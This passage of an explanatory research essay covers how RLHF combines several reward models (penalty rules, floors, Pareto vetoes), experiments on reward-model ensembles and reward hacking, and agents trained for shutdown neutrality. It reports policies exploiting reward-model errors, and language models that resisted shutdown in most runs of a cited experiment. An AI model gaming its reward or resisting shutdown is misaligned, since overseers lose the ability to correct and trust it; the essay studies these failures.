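*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives these three rules from one formula, assuming that developers don't know a response's true reward and that each reward model's score is equally likely to be right.

Imagine an adversary who can shift probability between the K scores to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary has to pay for this. The price is β times the *KL divergence* between the new probabilities and the equal ones, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The lowest total of expected reward and price is

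−β · ln[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_K/β)) / K],

where r₁ to r_K are the scores. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to shift anything and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is exact if the possible rewards follow a bell curve.

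With β at 1, the formula gives 3.67 for X, 4.67 for X-plus and 3.69 for Y. The penalty rule's 2.375 for Y is below 3, the lowest score that either model gives it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no probability distribution over the models' scores could justify a number that low. The full formula also avoids negative weights, because each model's weight is the probability that the adversary puts on its score. But these weights vary by response, with about 98% on B for X and about 99% on A for Y.

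The formula helps developers choose among the rules when the models all estimate the same thing. If A measures helpfulness and B measures harmlessness, there is no single true reward for the adversary to make worse. How to weigh one against the other is then a question about values, which the formula doesn't resolve.

### Floors on some of the scores

Developers may not want to choose weights. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) question what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. They instead propose maximizing one objective while keeping each of the others above a set minimum.

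Suppose the developers want the highest average score from A, with an average of at least 5 from B. The best policy gives X-plus 75% of the time and Y 25% of the time, which averages 6.75 from A and exactly 5 from B. Raising the floor to 5.1 would lower A's average by 0.125, or 1.25 points for each extra point from B. This rate is the floor's *Lagrange multiplier*. The floor implicitly gives B this weight relative to A, because the same policy maximizes A + 1.25·B, on which X-plus and Y both score 13 and X scores 10.75.

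During training, the multiplier rises while the policy is below the floor and falls once it is above. The floor therefore determines the weight. If the developers had set the floor at 3, X-plus alone would have met it and the multiplier would have been zero, but no policy can meet a floor of 9. Agnihotri and colleagues also note that estimation errors matter more for the floors than for the main objective. The main objective can guide training as long as it ranks responses correctly, but a floor depends on the actual values. Their method therefore applies each floor to a cautious lower estimate.

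The multiplier also depends on the reference policy, because most training includes a penalty for moving away from it, usually β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy. As Hahami and colleagues explain, the best policy then gives each response its probability under the reference policy times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With floors, the reward in this formula is A plus the multiplier times B.

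With the floor at 5 and β at 1, the multiplier is about 1.03 if the reference policy gives the three responses equally often. If it gives Y 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the multiplier is only about 0.54, because the policy already produces plenty of what B scores highly. B's weight almost halves even though the reward models and the floor haven't changed.

The floor can also come from the reference policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets its floor for helpfulness 70% of the way from the reference policy's average score to that of a greedy policy, which always picks the highest-scoring response. If those averages were 4 and 8, the floor would be 6.8. The final policy uses the multiplier's average over all of training.

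### Vetoes against a reference policy

A strict unanimity gate is the only rule here that leaves the preference gaps in place. It replaces the reference policy's response with a new one only if the new one *Pareto-dominates* it on the reward models' scores. Suppose X-plus dominates X, but Y neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them. If the reference policy gives X, the gate accepts X-plus and rejects Y. If it gives Y, the gate rejects both X and X-plus.

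*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test to evaluate image generators. Its Joint Domination Rate is the share of images that beat a baseline on every reward model, and its Joint Collapse Rate is the share that lose on every one. The paper's method reached a domination rate of 48% with two reward models but only 17% with four, so this kind of test probably gets much harder to pass as the committee grows.

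Using Pareto dominance in training doesn't guarantee that preferences stay incomplete. The method in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of outputs and sorts them into ranks. Outputs that nothing dominates go in the first rank, those that only first-rank outputs dominate go in the second, and so on. A weighted sum then orders the outputs within each rank. Suppose the group is X, X-plus and Y, and A's weight is 0.7. X-plus and Y share the first rank and X is in the second, so Y ranks above X without dominating it. If the group contains only X and Y, both are in the first rank and the weighted sum puts X ahead. The ranking is complete within each group, but how X compares with Y depends on what else the policy produced.

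*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that sets aside any response scoring above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. The averages for X, X-plus and Y are 6 from A and 5 from B, so that method would set aside all three, even though both models rank X and X-plus in the same order. The decision also depends on the group's size, and enlarging a group from 4 to 64 changed it for 16% of responses with two rewards. *GPDPO* recovers the clear comparisons by adding a training signal for every pair in which one response dominates the other and at least one of them was set aside. In the example, the new signal favors X-plus over X and doesn't compare either with Y.

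### Where a gate stops training

A gate can also apply to the policy as a whole. Suppose training changes the policy's parameters in small steps, each of which raises the policy's average score from every reward model, and stops when no such step exists. Each reward model has a *gradient*, which lists how fast the policy's average score from that model rises as each parameter increases. A small step raises that score if the step and the gradient point less than 90 degrees apart.

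When training stops, some weighted average of the models' gradients is zero, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. Otherwise, the shortest such average, d, would be nonzero. Every model's gradient would then be less than 90 degrees from d, because if one weren't, moving the average slightly towards it would make the average shorter. A small step in the direction of d would therefore raise every score, so training wouldn't have stopped.

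Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, use the standard term *Pareto stationary* for a point where a weighted average of the gradients is zero. They also describe an earlier algorithm, multiple gradient descent, which steps in the direction d. This algorithm gives each model a veto, but it still follows a weighted sum, with weights recalculated at every step. Similar methods now exist for language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that its step improves every objective unless the policy is already Pareto stationary, and *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its training converges to a Pareto stationary point.

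The weights at the stopping point depend on where training began. Suppose training can change only the length of the policy's answers. If x is the length in hundreds of words, A's score is 10 − (x − 1)² and B's is 10 − (x − 5)².

| Length at the start | Length at the end | Implied weights, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 100 words | 1 : 0 |
| 200 words | 200 words | 3 : 1 |
| 400 words | 400 words | 1 : 3 |
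| 700 words | 500 words | 0 : 1 |

At 200 words, A's score falls at a rate of 2 per hundred extra words and B's rises at a rate of 6, so the two cancel if A has three times B's weight. A developer who had chosen those weights and trained on the weighted sum would also have ended up at 200 words, but multiple gradient descent got there without anyone choosing them. Ye and Liu list this as a key disadvantage of the method, since its end point depends in complicated ways on the starting point and other settings. They propose that developers specify an extra criterion for choosing among the possible stopping points, which gives the choice of trade-off back to a person.

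The outcome also depends on whether the gate checks each prompt separately or checks averages over all prompts. Suppose the policy writes 200 words for half of its prompts and 400 for the other half. If the gate checks each prompt separately, the policy cannot change. If it checks averages, the average scores from A and B both start at 5 and would rise to 6 if every answer had 300 words. Training can therefore move towards 300 words on both kinds of prompt, with equal weights replacing the weights of 3 : 1 and 1 : 3.

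The same thing can happen with the three responses. Suppose the policy gives X to one prompt and Y to another that is equally common. Changing X to Y on the first prompt lowers A's score by 4 and raises B's by 5. Changing Y to X-plus on the second raises A's score by 5 and lowers B's by 4. A gate on individual responses blocks both changes, but a gate on averages allows them together because each model's average rises by half a point. John and David needed a binding contract to make these two swaps. With a gate on averages, the optimizer can make them without one. If the gate requires every small training step to raise both averages, however, the changes pass only if training makes them at similar rates.

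### Fixed and moving references

Suppose training can also make the answers more accurate, which raises both scores by up to 4 points. The policy starts with 300-word answers and none of these points, so both models score it 6. Training improves its accuracy first, and both scores rise to 10.

If the gate still compares the policy with the starting one, either score may fall back to 6. Developers who then maximize A's score can shorten the answers to about 217 words, which returns B's score to 6 and gives implied weights of about 2.4:1 in A's favor. If they update the reference policy after the accuracy gains, neither score may fall below 10, so the length stays at 300 words and the implied weights are equal. Updating the reference makes each veto stricter because neither score can lose what it has gained so far.

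Updating the reference policy has the opposite effect when training uses a KL penalty and a single combined reward. Suppose the reference policy gives Y 80% of the time and X and X-plus 10% each, the reward is the mean score, and β is 1. If the reference stays fixed, the best policy gives Y 78% of the time and X-plus 16%, however long training continues. If the new policy replaces the reference after each round, X-plus reaches 95% after ten rounds, because each update lets the policy move further and the influence of the starting policy fades.

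Developers use both fixed and updated references. Ba and colleagues set fixed targets in advance when some of their reward models are easy to exploit, and update the targets during training once only the stronger models remain. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a mixture of the starting policy and the current one as its reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tried updating the reference because a fixed one may limit how good a policy can become, but updating made little difference in its tests.

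### From a stopping point to the policy's preferences

The implied weights don't show that a policy trained behind a gate has become a utility maximizer with those weights. At 200 words the weights are 3 : 1, so a change that raised A's score by 1 and lowered B's by 2 would raise the weighted sum, but the gate would still reject it. The weights describe which trade-off is in balance at one point, whereas Harsanyi's theorem is about a group that uses the same weights for every choice it might face.

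The stopping point may not even be the best one for its own weights. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses the fact that if the objectives are convex (shaped like a single bowl when training minimizes them), no other point is better than a Pareto stationary one on every objective. Neural network objectives generally aren't convex, and *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that the methods it reviews can guarantee only stationarity for neural networks. A policy could therefore stop where a larger change would still raise every score.

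In principle, randomization removes part of this difficulty. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the average returns of all possible policies form a convex set, so every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum, as when John and David could toss a coin between plans. But a particular network may not be able to represent every mixture of two policies. Ye and Liu point out that training on a weighted sum can then miss some undominated points that multiple gradient descent can reach.

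A trained policy can also favor an option that its training signal ranks lower. In the KL example with a fixed reference, the mean ranks X-plus above Y, but the best policy gives Y almost five times as often. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a trained policy's probabilities follow the order of its rewards if the reference policy's probabilities already do.

A signal with gaps can still change the policy's behavior where the gaps are, because a policy has to give every response some probability. Suppose it starts with equal chances of X, X-plus and Y, and training compares only X-plus with X. If this doubles the relative weight of X-plus and halves that of X, the chances after rescaling are 14% for X, 57% for X-plus and 29% for Y. The policy now gives X-plus twice as often as Y, though training never compared them. This doesn't show that it prefers X-plus to Y, since an agent with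 a gap between two options may also choose one more often than the other. Testing for a preference would require improving Y slightly and checking whether the policy's choices change.

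## Experiments on reward-model committees and on agents trained to keep gaps

Training rules treat a reward model's score as that committee member's preference, but the score is only an estimate of what people want. This problem doesn't arise for John and David, because David can't be mistaken about liking anchovy. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so researchers have mostly judged reward-model committees by how good the trained policy's answers are by an outside standard. Some have tested training that acts only where the rewards agree, and others have trained a single agent to have preference gaps without using a committee.

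### Committees under optimization pressure

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a large reward model, called the *gold* model, instead. They label pairs of answers with the gold model, train a smaller reward model on those labels, and train a policy to score well on the smaller model. They then score the policy's answers with the gold model. If the policy's score from the smaller model keeps rising while its gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the smaller model's mistakes. This is called *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*.

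*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes two early studies of committees in this setting, both from 2023. In one, Thomas Coste and colleagues compared the mean score, the lowest score, and a rule that penalizes disagreement. The two more cautious rules, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty, substantially reduced overoptimization, particularly when some of the training labels were wrong.

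Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that do equally well on their training data can give very different scores once the policy starts producing other kinds of answers. Committees did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind of committee eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some faults. If an answer exploits a fault that every member has, they all score it highly, so letting any member veto an answer gives no protection.

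More recent experiments are less favorable to committees. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a single reward model with a committee of three that penalized disagreement. They made the committee's members smaller, so that the total size was about the same. This table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer written by a person:

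| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Committee of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

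On the instruction-following task, training against one reward model made the policy worse than it was before training. The committee prevented this, but its policies finished about where they had started. On the summaries, the committee did worse than the single reward model every time, and its smallest policy ended up worse than before training. Splitting a fixed budget among three models may make each of them less accurate, but that can't fully explain the result, because larger reward models didn't help the committee with the smallest policy. Four of the six committee results also come from a single training run.

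Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained policies against a committee of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds, combining their scores with the mean, the minimum or the disagreement penalty. They also trained a reward model with several specialized parts, called experts, and then averaged the experts' parameters to make one ordinary model. This merged model generally led to higher gold scores than any of the three committee rules when training used four or six specialized experts at a time. Its ranking is complete because it gives each answer a single score.

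These reward models predicted human preferences poorly. On pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, a single reward model picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The choice of rule made little difference to committees of such weak models, which scored 55.0% with the mean, 54.8% with the lowest score and 54.6% with the penalty. The merged model reached 57.6% at best.

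Reward models that differ only by chance can disagree a lot. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. For each answer, Banerjee and colleagues multiply the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy by the variance of the models' scores. The penalty is therefore larger where the models disagree, which favors staying near the reference policy, much as vetoes make a committee keep what it has.

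In their simulation of a choice among three options, training on noisy scores left the policy worse than choosing at random 39% of the time. Accounting for the variance of the scores reduced this to 0.15%. They also trained 80 policies with the variance penalty and 80 without, starting from the small language model GPT-2. Those trained with the penalty had more consistent gold scores. But the simulation assumes that each option's error is independent and that its variance is known. If all ten reward models learned the same mistake from their shared data, their scores would agree and the penalty would be small.

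### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab split each reward model's error into a part shared by the whole committee and a part unique to that model. Averaging the models' scores shrinks the unique parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between the models reveals only the unique parts.

This limits how much extra members can help. If the members' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, a committee of J members reduces the variance of the average error as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. With a correlation of 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no committee exceeds 2. Afrin and Shihab cite an analysis in which Guneet Kohli found that nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

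They also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the scores alone. Suppose reward models A and B score two equally likely answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 8 | 5 |
| Score from B | 6 | 5 |
| True quality, if the scores are roughly right | 7 | 5 |
| True quality, if the models share a large error | 4 | 8 |

In the third row, A overrates answer 1 by one point, B underrates it by one, and both are right about answer 2. In the last row, A overrates answer 1 by four points, B overrates it by two, and both underrate answer 2 by three. The scores and each model's average error are the same in both cases, but the better answer is different, so no rule for combining the scores can distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires outside information, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks answers, or assumptions about how the errors arise.

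The money pump proof has the same limitation when developers apply it to reward models. Vetoes stop any member's score from falling, but a bad answer could still replace a good one if the members share an error that makes them score the bad answer higher.

### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also analyze a simple form of optimization pressure, in which a developer draws K answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest average score. Each answer's average score is its true quality plus an error. The chosen answer scores at least as high as the answer with the highest true quality, so the quality lost by choosing it is at most the difference between the two answers' errors.

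The remaining question is how large the errors get when there are many answers. If extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation s, the largest of K errors averages at most s√(2 ln K). The same limit applies to the most negative error, so the average loss in quality is at most twice this amount. With s equal to 1:

| Answers searched | Limit on the average largest error | Limit on the average quality lost |
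|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.63 | 5.27 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 7.45 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.27 | 10.53 |

The limit grows slowly. Searching about a million answers only doubles the limit for 32.

By the same formula, four members with independent errors can search 1,048,576 answers before reaching the limit that one member reaches at 32. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they can search only 256. In general, the one-member number is raised to the power of the committee's effective size, which is 4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

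These are upper limits and don't predict how much quality a search will lose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of committee size, correlation and number of answers, and the average loss in quality never exceeded 12% of the limit. The limit also covers a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same bounds given those scores. Ordinary training may break this condition, because it keeps changing the policy in response to the reward models' mistakes.

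### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab then tested committees drawn from five reward models: three versions of DeBERTa, a Gemma model and a Mistral model. A sixth reward model, from the Llama family, stood in for true quality. Two small language models each wrote 32 answers to every prompt. The table compares one DeBERTa model with a committee of four, on a common scale where each reward model's scores have been standardized:

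| Policy and committee | Effective size | Overrating of the chosen answer | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, one member | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, four members | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B, one member | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 0.5B, four members | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four members were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. Compared with the single model, the committee reduced overrating of the chosen answers by 33% for one policy and 46% for the other, but it reduced the quality lost by only 10% and 16%. Scoring the chosen answer more accurately doesn't necessarily mean choosing a better one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding members from the effect of including models from other families.

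A further test avoided this problem by trying all 31 possible committees of the five models. It used GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, about 3% of them correct. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer. With all five members, choosing by mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Choosing by the lowest score, by the disagreement penalty, or by a rule that weights members by how their errors vary together gave 13 each, while the best single reward model gave 9.

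These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the mean. The committee of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did alone on average, though the true gain could plausibly be between 0.3 and 5.8 points. Still, on 32 of the 44 problems that had a correct answer, a wrong answer had the highest mean score.

The results also depend on the choice of outside standard. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as standards. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the two would tend to disagree about which open-ended answers were good. Random error in the standard also looks like an error shared by the whole committee, because it shifts every member's measured error by the same amount. Two standards with independent errors can correct for this. In Fu and Xue's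 experiments, however, the gold model learned from the same human preferences as the smaller reward models, so it could easily share their mistakes.

### Training only where the rewards agree

If the members' disagreement shows where their scores are unreliable, training could ignore those cases. Ono and colleagues do something similar with a single reward model. Their policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. They give an answer more weight the further the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the answer's reward across that average.

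This amounts to a committee of every reward model within a certain distance of the trained one. An answer gets a positive weight only if all of them score it on the same side of the average. The method gives the other answers negative weights, so training pushes them the opposite way from what the trained model's scores would imply, whereas a veto would only ignore them.

The method raised the smallest policy's win rate on summaries from 21.0% to 60.0%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's win rate on instructions from 26.9% to 48.6%. It made little difference to Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where the win rate was 66.0%, against 66.9% with ordinary training. The method still needed a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, the gold score collapsed with or without their method.

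Other methods look for agreement between different rewards. The filter that Xu and colleagues build on, called GD²PO, drops an answer if it is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another, so it drops X, X-plus and Y from a group of those three. If a bad response that scores 1 from A and 0 from B is added, the averages fall to 4.75 and 3.75, and the filter keeps X-plus even though its own scores of 8 and 4 haven't changed.

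Adding a third reward makes the filter less stable. Enlarging the group from 4 answers to 64 changed 16% of its decisions with two rewards and 27% with three. Replacing the other answers in a group of 4 changed 9% of decisions with two rewards and 16% with three. In groups of 64, replacing the other answers still changed 5% with two rewards and 6% with three.

Many of the dropped answers were useful. With two rewards, 23% matched the correct answer exactly, and 88% were comparable to at least one other answer in the group, meaning that one of the two was at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. With three rewards, the figures were 27% and 87%. GPDPO's extra training signal recovers these comparisons and keeps the gaps.

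Xu and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 3,920 examples of calling software tools. One reward measured whether the calls were correct, and another increased with the length of the model's reasoning, up to 512 words. Some runs added a third reward for using the right format. Simple programs calculated all three, so the conflicts between them came from the goals and not from errors in trained reward models.

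The table shows the number of correct answers on API-Bank, a test with 597 questions. GRPO adds the rewards and then compares each answer with its group, while GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them.

| Model and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 361 | 364 | 373 | 388 |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 387 | 391 | 386 | 394 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 357 | 365 | 373 | 378 |
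| Qwen3-4B, three | 383 | 372 | 378 | 390 |

GPDPO came first every time, but the margins were small and each figure comes from a single training run. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of 597 questions would often differ by about 15 questions. The models here were all tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer, but only repeated training runs could show how much of the difference is due to chance.

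Xu and colleagues also tried changing parts of the method, using Qwen3-1.7B and two rewards:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full GPDPO | 388 |
| Pairs adjust the main training signal instead of adding their own | 381 |
| One answer must beat the other on every reward, with no ties | 379 |
| The reference policy stays fixed | 375 |
| No signal from pairs (GD²PO) | 373 |
| Pairs ranked by the sum of the rewards | 369 |

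Ranking the pairs by the sum of the rewards, which orders every pair whose sums differ, did worst of all. This is some evidence that a signal with gaps can be more useful than one that fills them in. But the main training signal in the version with gaps still added up the rewards, so its overall training signal did not preserve the gaps. The experiment tests whether filling them in a second time helps.

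The fixed reference in the fourth row is the starting policy. In full GPDPO, the reference is the policy that wrote the current batch of answers, and it changes at every training step. Keeping it fixed lowered the score by 13 questions here, whereas updating it had made little difference in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

As training went on, the share of the policy's answer pairs in which each answer did better on a different reward fell faster with GPDPO than with the other methods. This was a change in the answers the policy produced, not a committee completing its preferences, because the rule for comparing answers stayed the same throughout.

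### Gaps that disappear before training starts

A reward model may also fill in gaps in the preferences of the people who labeled its training data. Annotators usually see two answers and must choose one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who can't compare the answers has no way to say so, and may choose the other answer if shown the same pair again. In the training data, these gaps look like mistakes.

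Standard reward-model training assumes that the chance a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. A difference of d gives a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so equal scores give 50%. Suppose an annotator prefers X-plus to X nine times in ten, but chooses at random when comparing Y with either one. No set of scores can fit these choices, because Y would need the same score as both X and X-plus, while X-plus would need a higher score than X.

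If the annotator compares each pair equally often, the scores that fit best put X-plus 0.58 above Y and Y 0.58 above X. The reward model then predicts that the annotator will choose as follows:

| Choice | What the annotator does | What the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X-plus over X | 90% | 76% |
| X-plus over Y | 50% | 64% |
| Y over X | 50% | 64% |

The reward model ranks Y in the middle, though the annotator had no preference about it. This removes the gap before anyone combines the reward model with others, so a veto in the committee can't restore it.

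The same problem affects tests of whether language models have complete preferences. If researchers make a model choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function to its choices, they will get a complete ranking whether or not the model has gaps. A better test is to sweeten one of the options. Suppose a model picks X over Y half the time, and picks X-plus, a slightly improved X, over X 90% of the time. If X and Y tie and the model's choices are just noisy, the formula above implies that it should pick X-plus over Y 90% of the time. If it has a preference gap, it may still pick X-plus over Y only half the time.

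Benavoli and colleagues also worry about how a machine responds to these apparent mistakes. In their model, the machine either acts by itself or lets a person decide. It has less reason to defer if it estimates that the person is unreliable and has little uncertainty about what the person wants. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare could therefore make a machine less likely to accept their supervision, unless it allows for gaps in their preferences or tracks its own uncertainty.

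### Agents trained to choose their shutdown time at random

Thornley's shutdown proposal needs only a single agent, not a committee. The agent has preference gaps between futures of different lengths, where length depends on when the agent is shut down. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have these gaps using a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories. An agent plays a series of rounds and earns less when it repeats a length it has already chosen. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths.

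In a simplified version, an agent plays two rounds and chooses between a short and a long game in each. It earns 1 point for playing well at either length, but only half a point in the second round if it repeats the length from the first. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5 points. If the agent picks the short game with probability p in each round, the chance of a repeat is p² + (1 − p)², so it earns an average of 2 − ½[p² + (1 − p)²] points, which is highest at 1.75 when p = ½. Training to maximize reward therefore leads the agent to choose at random.

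The agents move around a small grid and collect coins. They can also step on a button that makes the game last longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out the two measures that Cullen and colleagues use:

- *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the chance of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
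- *Usefulness* takes the coins that the agent collects in games of each length, as a share of the most that any policy could be expected to collect at that length. It then averages these shares, weighted by how often the agent chooses each length.

Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures. A neutral agent keeps choosing at random between the shorter and longer games even when the longer one has far more coins, so it has a preference gap between the two lengths rather than being indifferent.

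### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that longer games are often better and that a neutral agent ignores this. If an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one, it earns two coins by always choosing the long game. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and earns 1.5 coins on average, but its Usefulness is still 1 because it collects every coin available at whichever length it has chosen. If the long game had 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5.

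Thorstad compares this to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as an agent that does its best at each length ignores its ability to affect the length. Thorstad notes that the number of coins lost has no limit. But a neutral agent with two lengths to choose from never loses more than half of the total if it plays well at both. With ten lengths, it could lose up to 90%.

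Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. The disagreement is about whether safety is worth this loss of usefulness, which depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working in 88% to 95% of runs.

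Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely if the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that clear requests may be enough in most cases. He also argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

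Thornley's proposal is an additional safeguard for when other training has failed to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. The fact that current models usually comply with clear requests is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave. Thorstad is right that someone needs to show that such agents are likely, but if they are, the protection could be worth losing half the coins.

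Benavoli and colleagues propose another solution, in which shutdown instructions have absolute priority over the agent's tasks, so that no amount of success at a task can make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction. Such an agent could have complete preferences, but they would violate continuity, because no better result would justify even a tiny chance of ignoring the instruction. This result is theoretical so far, and Benavoli and colleagues say that such priorities are hard to learn from preference data.

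### Whether a neutral agent leaves the button alone

High scores for Neutrality and Usefulness don't guarantee that an agent will leave a shutdown button alone. In the grid, a perfectly neutral agent chooses the longer game half the time, and it has to press the button to get it. A direct test of whether such an agent would give up resources to influence its shutdown time would offer it a move that gives up a coin and changes only the probability of each game length.

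The earlier table in which interfering with the button earns an extra $100 is a harder case. An agent that interferes in both situations scores 1 on both measures, because the chance of a press is still one half and it earns the full $1,100 whether or not the button is pressed. An agent that leaves the button alone in both also has a Neutrality of 1, but its Usefulness is only 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

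So the two measures favor the plan Wentworth worried about. Calculating them separately for each situation doesn't help, because the agent then gets the maximum score by interfering half the time in each. Designers who want the agent to leave the button alone would need to penalize interference directly or make sure it never benefits the agent.

### Training that could close the gaps

The drawback that Thorstad identifies also gives developers a reason to remove the gaps later. Suppose they keep training a neutral agent to collect as many coins as possible, in the version where the short game has one coin and the long game has two. If the agent chooses the long game with probability p, it collects 1 + p coins on average, so the training will push p from one half towards 1. The agent ends up preferring longer games, even though it has no subagents that could agree to a contract.

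This is the outside process that Wentworth and Lorell described, and its pressure comes from the developers' complete preference for more coins. That pressure would be weaker if both lengths offered the same number of coins, and the developers could counter it by continuing to use the DReST reward. One could train a neutral agent on coins alone, record p along the way to measure how quickly the gap closes, and check whether a gap that the new training does not cover also closes.

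Testing the contract argument itself is harder, because it would take a single system with preference gaps, separate parts that can each block a change, and a way for those parts to make binding deals. The reward-model committees have members that disagree, but the members only produce scores. The agents in the contract experiments could make deals, but each had its own complete goal from the start. The DReST agents have gaps, but they weren't built from parts that could bargain. A researcher could combine these features by giving several learning agents joint control of one policy, giving each a veto, and letting them propose contracts before each round. If the agents gave up their vetoes in return for others, and the policy then ranked every pair of outcomes the same way from round to round, that would be the first direct evidence for the process Wentworth and Lorell describe.
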